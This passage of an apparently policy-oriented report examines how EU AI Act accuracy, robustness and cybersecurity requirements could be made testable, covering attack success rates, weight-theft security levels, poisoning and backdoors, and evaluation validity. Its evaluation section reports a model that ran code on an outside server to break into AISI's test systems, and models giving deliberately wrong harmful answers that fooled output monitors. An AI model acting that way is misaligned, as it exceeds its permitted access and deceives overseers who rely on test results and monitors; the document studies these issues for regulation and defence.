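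The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be clear enough to guide a provider in a specific case. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's request allows standards for particular domains and calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

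The layered scheme also has problems. It gives slow-moving committees more documents to write, and it lets providers propose tests that they will later take. Those proposals would be only informative until the standards bodies adopted them, so the newest methods would carry no presumption of conformity.

### Worst-case error for image classifiers

For a system that sorts images into categories, engineers can define robustness exactly. Take a classifier f, a test image x with the correct label y, and a set S(x) of permitted changes to the image. The set usually contains every image x′ within some distance ε of the original:

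S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The worst-case error is the share of test images for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong label:

worst-case error = (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) ≠ yᵢ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The whole image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one x′.

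Nobody can try every altered input x′, so attacks can give only a lower bound on the worst-case error, while a mathematical proof can give an upper bound. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 images without any interference, and that testers find a harmful change for another 220. The worst-case error is then at least 30 per cent. If a proof rules out harmful changes for 550 of the remaining 700 images, 150 are undecided and the error is at most 45 per cent. This classifier would neither pass nor fail a legal limit of 40 per cent unless the rule also stated who has to settle the question. Either the provider must prove that the error is within the limit, or the authority must find enough successful attacks to show that it is not.

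The international standards on neural networks cover both formal and statistical methods. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a notice from Britain's standards body, describes the standard as a methodology for selecting and applying formal methods, which prove that a network has a property. The Greek body's page for a later part, ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, gives its scope as a methodology for statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of inputs. Proofs are wanted, according to another BSI notice, because performance on some inputs may not represent performance on others, and testing every input is impossible. But formal methods rely on restrictive assumptions, as Tamponi and colleagues note. Both scopes cover how to assess a network, but neither mentions a level of robustness that it must reach.

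Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain a guarantee for a large classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version given here in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the original image smaller than the certified radius R can then alter the answer:

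R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It turns 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The method works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the leading label stays in the lead. The system has to estimate pA and pB from a finite number of copies, so it uses cautious values for both, and the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

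A radius of 0.64 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An attacker who spread the permitted change evenly could shift each value by about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 256-level scale. Turning a single white pixel black is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which the guarantee does not cover.

The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, and a stable answer can be wrong. A regulator would therefore want the "certified accuracy" at a stated radius, which is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The figure applies only to the smoothed system, so the provider would have to sell that version and run the classifier many times for every image. More noise gives a larger radius if pA and pB stay the same, but it also hides detail, so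 the classifier makes more mistakes.

The guarantee does not carry over to rephrased text. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but words have no comparable scale. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word and keep the meaning. The distance between two strings of text is therefore a poor guide to whether they should get the same answer. Researchers have defined a safe radius for word substitutions, but it covers a narrow set of changes. If each of ten words has five permitted substitutes, there are 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) versions of the sentence, but none of them changes the word order, translates the sentence or makes the same request through a story.

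### Attack success rates for language models

For language models, testers usually have to sample attacks and count the failures:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

A robustness figure depends heavily on what counts as success. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a company's advisory chatbot with 200 attacks, which extracted its hidden instructions in 23 per cent of cases and obtained prohibited advice in 8 per cent. A second company could truthfully have advertised that the safety filter in its system for writing marketing copy blocked 99.2 per cent of overtly harmful outputs. But the same filter let through 34 per cent of misleading claims in a test of 150 probes that sought technically true but deceptive statements.

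A count also gives only an estimate of the underlying rate. If the 200 attacks on the chatbot had been a random sample of independent attempts, 16 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 5 to 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

A test with no successes can only put an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 299, this is just under 5 per cent, so a tester who sees no success in 299 attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 attempts without a success.

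A low rate per attempt may still be too high, because attackers can try again. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. To keep this chance down to 1 per cent, the rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and a tester would need nearly 30,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate it. The chatbot that Paul and Nandy tested answered 12,000 queries a day. If one query in a thousand were an attack and each attack had a 1 per cent chance, the company could expect at least one success in a month with 97 per cent probability. A requirement has to say whether its limit applies to one attempt, one attacker or one month of use.

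This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, which testers can easily fail to ensure. Suppose they run ten different prompts 30 times each and see no success in 300 runs. If each prompt always produces the same result, they have made only ten independent observations, and the 95 per cent bound is 26 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Testers could therefore easily satisfy a rule that set a minimum number of runs but did not require the attempts to vary.

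Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to the collection of attacks the testers sampled from. Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have done worse against attackers who adapted to them. A fixed public test set would also let a provider prepare for the exact questions, so a requirement would have to specify who chooses the attacks and how often they change. Deciding how much effort the testers should make and whether the result reflects real use is harder, and no sample size can solve either problem.

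As with the six stops in the brake test, the number of permitted failures matters as much as the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the 1 per cent limit, would still fail about 78 per cent of the time if the test allowed no successes in 299 attempts. The test would protect the public but reject many acceptable products. If the rule allowed one success, testers would need 473 attempts to support the same claim at the same confidence.

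Language models would also struggle to meet the 6th Circuit's demand that crash dummy tests give identical results under identical conditions, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties rather than of individual outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and the random seeds (the starting values for the model's random choices), then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed. Two laboratories could get different answers, but their failure rates should agree within a stated margin. This would not literally meet the court's definition, but it is close to how NHTSA came to check its dummies, which have to respond within a tolerance.

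A pass also becomes outdated as the system changes. The advisory chatbot drew its answers from a document collection that the company rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the share of false answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, although nobody had changed the model. Because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, the test method would have to state which changes trigger a new test. Bisconti and Galisai want the provider to write down this rule in advance. Repeating the full test after every change could cost too much, so they suggest monitoring some properties continuously and testing others periodically.

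### Setting the threshold

Paul and Nandy offer a formula for the acceptance criterion. They express robustness as a pass rate, the share of attacks that a system withstands, and calculate the required rate as

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_claim − δ).

Here τ_claim is the rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the performance loss the provider declares tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum for the field. The system passes if its measured rate is at least τ. The software records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can challenge them.

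Suppose the floor is 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.05. A provider that claims 0.92 must reach 0.87, while one that claims 0.84 must reach only 0.80, the floor. This gives providers a reason to understate performance, although customers might punish a low claim if they read and understood the documentation. A provider whose system achieves 0.92 could claim 0.85 instead, and the system could then get worse by seven more points and still pass. The brake rule creates no such incentive because every car has to stop within the same distance.

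A higher floor would reduce the problem, but the number for that floor is missing. Paul and Nandy would take it from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. The company whose chatbot they tested had done no adversarial testing before, so it is hard to see what robustness claim its documents could have contained. They report that the chatbot failed, but their account of the result does not give the floor, the claim or the tolerance.

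The formula also ignores sampling error. If a system withstands 176 of 200 attacks, its measured rate is 0.88 and it passes a threshold of 0.87, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.83. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the threshold, so providers would have to run more tests or exceed the threshold by a larger margin.

The formula is still useful because it makes the provider commit to a number before the test, and an authority could then hold the provider to that number. It amounts to a process requirement with a minimum result, and how strict it is depends on who sets the minimum.

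### Accuracy as a value judgement

No measurement can determine how many errors are acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show this with software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One real app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. If 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" misses every case but is also 99.8 per cent accurate.

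The choice remains difficult with two useful programs. Take the same 10,000 people and suppose these results:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed, out of 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 3.5% | 12.3% |

Program B is more accurate and more precise. Program A finds four more cancers but raises 400 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a melanoma is more than 100 times as bad as frightening a healthy person and sending them for an examination. A doctor, a patient and a hospital manager could agree on all the facts and still disagree about this ratio. Some people would object to any ratio that weighs a death against the efficiency of a health service.

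Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find such judgements in the choice of metrics, the way they are combined, the test data, and the thresholds. A combined score such as the F-score merges precision and recall into one number, which hides the weight given to each. The data matter because melanoma can look different in different populations. If a test set with 20 cancers has to be balanced by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis, many groups will contain no cancers. The overall score can then be high even though nobody knows how the program performs for those groups.

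They expect harmonised standards to leave these choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the law, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value. They also say that scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates.

Regulators can set a threshold even when it requires a value judgement. They did so when they chose a stopping distance of 70 metres, which balances lives against the cost of brakes. A committee of engineers lacks the authority to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable, but a legislature or a medical regulator has that authority and could use it once somebody has defined the test. So the accuracy threshold is missing partly because nobody has made that decision, whereas for attacks on language models the test itself is still in doubt.

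Bisconti and Galisai would let each sector set its own thresholds. They argue that general standards cannot set thresholds that make sense everywhere, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. In their view, a general standard should define families of tests and leave "hooks" for sector profiles. A clinical profile could then require a minimum recall for a stated share of sick patients, while a railway profile could use the same tests with different limits.

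Such profiles could fill in the three parts that Article 15 leaves open. The values below are only illustrations.

| Part | Reader of medical scans | Advisory chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Correct diagnosis despite small numerical changes to the image | Refusal to give prohibited advice when attacked |
| Test method | 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, with a certificate for each | 473 different attacks, drawn at random from a collection the provider has not seen, one attempt each |
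| Acceptance criterion | At least 70% correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 | At most one success |

An authority could enforce the rule in either column, but both would be narrow, like the brake rule. The first would not protect patients from a scanner that produces unfamiliar images, and the second would not protect users from a new kind of attack. A provider could therefore comply with either rule and still sell an unsafe product.

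### The draft European standard

Committee drafts are confidential, so the public mostly sees titles, short scope statements and dates. prEN 18229-2, the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework", was the draft meant to support the accuracy and robustness parts of Article 15. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* described it as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for both properties. The working group had revised the text and was due to send it to the Commission before public enquiry. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the draft to set out how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document.

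The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to a different subject. In July, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed it as "Transparency", alongside separate parts on logging and human oversight, but listed no part on accuracy or robustness. The project pages of DIN, the German standards body, all titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, show that new projects on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) began on 4 August 2026. Neither project's page lists a draft.

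DIN lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document on transparency. DIN probably hasn't updated the title, so the draft is likely to contain little about robustness.

The new division matches the European Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects. Despite the August date, the committee has earlier work to build on, because a working-group text on both subjects existed in February. How much of that text will be kept in the new parts is not public.

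According to the scope statement on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, Part 4 will provide requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector". StandICT.eu, a site that follows European work on digital standards, also lists Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi as a chair in its entry for the transparency part. He is presumably the Bisconti who argues that general standards should contain no sector thresholds, so the argument comes from someone close to the drafting. If the committee follows it, sector profiles will have to set the pass marks. The Luxembourg list of the committee's major projects includes no such profiles for medicine, hiring or credit.

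## What would a measurable cybersecurity requirement need to specify?

Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and the standards bodies have a full draft standard for this, prEN 18282. They sent it to public enquiry in May 2026, three months before they started their new projects on accuracy and robustness.

Cybersecurity for AI covers two tasks that need different tests. A developer has to stop attackers from stealing or altering the model, especially its weights. The developer also has to keep the model behaving properly when attackers feed it hostile data or prompts.

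Protecting a model's weights is much like protecting any other valuable file. An inspector can check who has access, where the copies are and whether the logs work. Testers have to attack the model to find out whether hostile data or prompts can change its behaviour. As with robustness, a failed attack is weak evidence about the attacks nobody tried.

The two tasks are connected because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the computing cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

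### Security levels for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 people, including some from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
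| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights kept on a completely isolated network |

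The researchers asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

An assessor can check most of the listed measures, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether together they provide the stated protection. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. From SL3 upwards, the developer must also hire an elite outside team to attack its systems. Such a team can find weaknesses, but it can't imitate an intelligence service whose methods are secret. Every assessor could therefore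 reach the same result using the list of controls, even if that result predicts real thefts poorly.

The researchers also warn that strong protection against one method of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Guarding the stored weights closely does little good if an engineer has left a second copy on an ordinary server. A legal rule therefore shouldn't use an average score as its test for compliance. A company with 49 of 50 required controls would score 98 per cent and could still lose the weights because of the missing one.

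RAND calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They don't cover data poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data.

### A specification for the highest level

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. In an undated talk titled *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She could only estimate because the companies do not publish their levels.

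*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that begins to turn the highest security level, SL5, into a specification. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the leading developers and wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Its hypothetical attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

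The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of these controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the draft fills in some of them. At least two cleared people must be present in the protected zones at all times. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible outside secure containers, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. An inspector could check these requirements by comparing the equipment against a list and timing the guards.

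Other blanks remain, such as which commands need a second person's approval and how often the organisation must test for leaks. The organisation also sets the value of the control that would be easiest to measure, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the weights. If the weights take up W bytes and a thief should need at least T seconds to copy them, the outgoing connection may carry at most

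B = W ÷ T

bytes per second. For a model of 2 terabytes and a period of one year, the limit is 2 × 10¹² ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 63,000 bytes per second. An assessor could test it by trying to send data faster. With these numbers filled in, the control becomes a performance requirement as clear as the one for brakes.

A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could still steal them in only three months. The limit also restricts legitimate use. If a token takes about four bytes, the enclave could send out about 16,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a research team but far too few for a chatbot with millions of users. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some expecting little disruption to legitimate use and others severe harm. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its best models internally to automate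 AI research.

The draft is much less specific about hostile data. Organisations must hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically and have people review anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They set an alarm response time in minutes, but they don't specify how much poisoned data screening must catch, and each organisation chooses its own detection thresholds.

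Companies may not be able to reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that they need government help, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay for SL5, because each added layer of protection costs more and much of the benefit goes to society. The court in *Chrysler* let a regulator force companies to develop new technology, but carmakers could install airbags without this kind of government help. A law requiring SL5 would have to give the government a role in meeting it.

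NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their model weights and training data. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, took its present name in October 2026, after the White House told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". It is still in development, and so far NIST has published a concept paper for the project and an annotated outline for one of its five planned uses.

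### The EU Code of Practice

The EU addresses the theft of advanced models in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers must protect their models and physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout each model's life, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft.

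What counts as adequate security depends largely on the developer. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on a specified "Security Goal". Under the code's text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer writes a framework that sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and describes at a high level the security measures needed at each tier. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

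This is a process requirement, and how much an assessor can check depends on what the developer writes. A developer that names SL3 as its goal gives the assessor a list of measures to compare with the company's systems, whereas one that promises protection against "relevant threats" leaves the assessor to decide which threats are relevant.

The chapter also encourages developers to find more efficient methods that are at least as secure. But to prove that a new method meets that standard, a developer would need a way to measure security outcomes. No such measure exists for capable attackers, so RAND's levels rest on expert opinion.

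### The published ETSI baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard numbered EN 304 223, already covers the security of AI systems from design to disposal. An earlier version, announced in April 2025, had 13 principles and 72 trackable items (ETSI, 2025). An auditor could check some of the standard's provisions fully and others hardly at all.

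| Requirement | What an auditor could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets | Whether it matches the models, data and servers on site | Whether anything is missing from both |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Whether the policy is online and clear | Whether the company acts on reports |
| Release cryptographic hashes for shared model components | Whether a recomputed hash matches | Whether the component was sound to begin with |
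| Document where public training data came from | Whether sampled files lead back to the stated source | Whether somebody had poisoned the source |
| Log system and user actions | Whether a test action appears in the log | Whether the log would reveal a skilled attacker |
| Test security before release | Whether the tests took place | Which results are good enough |
| Protect confidential weights proportionately | Which protections exist | What is proportionate |
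| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Whether the developer considered them | Which attacks, how much effort and what failure rate |

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. Comparing hashes comes closest of all these checks to the *Chrysler* court's ideal of a test that gives identical results every time. But a matching hash only shows that a file is the one the developer released, so a model that was already poisoned when the developer released it would still pass.

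The wording of the ETSI standard also matters to an auditor, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard requires security testing but only recommends independent testers, so a company that tests its own system can comply. Developers must document the origin of public training data, but the standard only recommends recording each web page's address and when they copied it, and an auditor would struggle to trace a file without these details.

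ETSI also refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing systems against the standard. The guidance may make audits more consistent, but the standard's main text gives no failure rate for an auditor to apply.

Following ETSI EN 304 223 probably does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports, and the Commission sent its AI standardisation request only to CEN and CENELEC.

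### The draft standard prEN 18282

The draft meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). It covers five kinds of threat:

- In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data used to train a model, or the documents a system retrieves while in use.
- In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates a ready-made component that the provider trains further or builds into its own model.
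- In model evasion, the attacker uses crafted inputs to make the system fail.
- In a confidentiality attack, the attacker works out training data, model parameters or hidden instructions, for instance from the system's answers.
- The draft also covers flaws in the model itself that an attacker can exploit.

The provider first identifies its system's vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It then chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. For data poisoning, a provider might restrict who can add training data, look for unusual files, stop training if it finds any, remove them and retrain, and limit what the system can do in case it missed any. The clause on threats specific to generative AI is little more than a page long.

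The draft covers the part of cybersecurity that is hardest to test and leaves the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards and laws, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and its own set of standards. Breaking into a data centre and copying a model's weights therefore falls mostly under those other rules.

The testing clause covers much of what a usable test method would need. Its headings include the events that trigger a new test, resistance to poisoning, the choice of relevant attacks, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Another heading covers what the attacker knows. Two laboratories that made different assumptions about this could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, because an attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes will mislead the model, while one who sees only the answers has to experiment.

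The last heading in the testing clause is "Acceptance criteria". The free public sample includes only the contents list, introduction and opening clauses, so it does not show what a system must achieve to pass. According to its scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but these could be numerical limits or a checklist of steps.

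The sample suggests that the draft sets few numerical limits. The acceptance clause takes up only part of page 39, which leaves no room for separate limits on poisoning, evasion and data leaks in systems as different as hiring tools and medical devices. The draft also has no normative references, meaning documents that users must follow to comply, so it cannot bring in binding limits from elsewhere. The acceptance clause probably describes how a provider should set and justify its own criteria.

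According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the measures don't guarantee protection against some attacks. A requirement can still be firm despite these limits, as the brake standard is even though it doesn't prevent every crash.

A more serious problem is that providers may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they justify the choice in their documentation. Some flexibility is sensible, since a technique that works for image classifiers may not exist for language models. But without a common test for the technique and its alternative, an assessor must judge the provider's argument rather than its system. The committee could keep the flexibility and solve most of this problem by requiring the alternative to achieve the same result in the same test. CEN-CENELEC may still change the text after the public enquiry.

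### Two sample requirements

Two draft rules show the difference between inspecting controls and testing behaviour. Their numbers are illustrative, and a legislature would still have to choose the sanctions.

A rule on access to model weights could read:

> The developer keeps a list of every copy of the weights. No employee can export the weights without a second person's approval. The outgoing connection is too slow to carry a full copy in less than a year. An outside assessor with one employee's valid credentials tries to export the weights 50 times, by different routes. All 50 attempts must fail, and each must appear in the security log within an hour.

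| Part of the rule | Can an assessor verify it today? |
|---|---|
| The listed copies are where the developer says | Yes, by inspection |
| No other copies exist | Partly, because a search can find copies but cannot prove there are none |
| One employee cannot export the weights | Yes, for the routes the assessor tries |
| The log records every attempt | Yes, for the 50 attempts |
| The connection is slow enough | Yes, by measuring it |

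This rule consists mostly of design requirements, and an authority could enforce it now. The few companies that train the most advanced models all store very large files in data centres, so the same controls would probably suit them all. The rule would need updating as their hardware changes. A company could comply and still have its weights stolen, for example if two employees worked together or an intelligence service knew of a software flaw that others had not discovered.

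A rule on data poisoning could read:

> The developer records the source and date of every training file. No outside file enters the training store before passing a screen. An outside assessor submits 1,000 poisoned files of kinds the developer has not seen, and the screen must catch at least 950. The finished model must contain no behaviour that an attacker planted.

| Part of the rule | Can an assessor verify it today? |
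|---|---|
| The developer has recorded sources and dates | Yes, for a sample of files |
| Unscreened files cannot enter the store | Yes, for the routes the assessor tries |
| The screen catches 950 of 1,000 planted files | Yes, but only for the kinds of poison the assessor thought of |
| The finished model contains no planted behaviour | No |

The screening test gives a number, but as with robustness tests, the result could be far worse against attackers who adapt to the defence.

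The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, or a developer could pass by rejecting almost everything. Suppose a developer screens a billion documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned. A screen that catches 95 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones would miss 50 poisoned documents and flag about 10 million clean ones. A person reviewing one flagged document per minute would need more than 90 working years to finish. Thiergart and colleagues would let organisations review only a sample of the flagged documents. Whether the 50 missed documents matter depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to change the model.

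The public cares most about the last sentence of the rule, but no assessor can verify it by sampling prompts. An attacker can plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A million test prompts that each contained 1,000 different sequences would cover 0.1% of them. The statistics used for attack success rates don't help either, because the attacker picks the trigger and will avoid phrases that testers are likely to try.

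A regulator could drop that sentence and still require the records and the screening. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone reports that a website was tampered with on a certain date, a developer with good records can check whether it used the affected pages and which models it trained on them.

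## Can today's evaluations support a pass or fail decision?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many of them before each release, mostly to guide their own decisions. An authority that wants to fine a company or block a release needs more from a test, because the company will contest the result. The test has to measure the property that the law protects, give the same result when two competent laboratories run it, and stay valid as models improve. The model also must not behave differently because it is being tested.

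Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art, which presupposes that suitable tests exist. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point to this requirement in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, but they consider the present evidence too weak for the conclusions that developers and governments base on it.

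### Measuring the right property

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Cheating undermines this because a model can get a good score without having the skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside server to try to get into AISI's test systems. No information leaked, but a model that found an answer key this way would get the same mark as one that had solved the task. AISI has built an automatic monitor to detect cheating, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

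Attack tests can also count failed attacks as successes. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models responded to harmful requests with answers that looked dangerous but were deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tried. A tester who trusts such a monitor will record a successful attack and judge the model less safe than it is.

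Research shows that reported differences in attack success rates often come from measurement choices rather than the quality of the attacks. If one developer tries every prompt once, and another tries each prompt ten times and counts any success, two equally safe models can have attack success rates of 5 and 40 per cent. A law can fix the number of attempts, but no definition of success would stop a model from cheating or giving fake answers, so testers have to catch those cases themselves.

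### How tests wear out

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which testers compare models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a formal model of how a benchmark loses its value. They write a system's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. The variance of the score for a given quality is then

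Var(s | q) = Var(ξ) + σ²/B²,

where σ² is the variance of ε. If validity halves, the random error doubles. Take a system that is truly 5 points on the right side of a legal limit, and a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Without any bias, the system would fail by bad luck less than 1 per cent of the time. With half the validity, it would fail about 11 per cent of the time.

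Validity is the sum of what the individual questions contribute:

B = Σ ω φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of a question, c is the ability of the best models, and ω is the weight of the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. The last term, z, measures from 0 to 1 how predictable the question has become, for instance because it leaked. A question is therefore most useful when the best models can only just answer it and have never seen it. As models improve, easy questions no longer distinguish between them. Models outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, less than 18 months after its release.

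Contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, also biases results. Suppose a model has trained on half the harmful prompts in a safety test. If it refuses all of those and 90 per cent of the new ones, its measured failure rate is 5 per cent, although it fails on 10 per cent of new prompts. Repeating the test would not reveal the error. Contamination has the opposite effect in a test of dangerous skills, where a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is.

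The model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* is a simplification. Scores on an exhausted benchmark usually bunch near the top, but its formula predicts a wider spread. The model also describes a benchmark for ranking the best systems rather than enforcing a limit. A brake test that requires cars to stop within 70 metres can still identify a car that fails, even if nearly all modern cars pass. Similarly, a test of minimum safety needs questions near the legal limit, however capable the best systems are, so a test of basic accuracy could remain useful for years if its questions stayed secret.

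Tests for an upper limit on dangerous abilities go out of date more easily. A test can show that a model is below a limit only if it includes tasks as hard as the limit. In June, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks and would have needed to write harder ones. Partly on the basis of additional information from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.2, METR was "uncertain" but thought that full automation of AI research was unlikely. A developer can use a judgement like this, but an authority would have trouble defending it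 as a test result.

Testers therefore have to keep writing new tasks. AISI has built progressively harder hacking tests since 2023 to keep up with the models, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI estimated performance on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At the faster pace, the measure would rise about 34-fold in two years, and the European committee has already spent longer than that on its AI standards.

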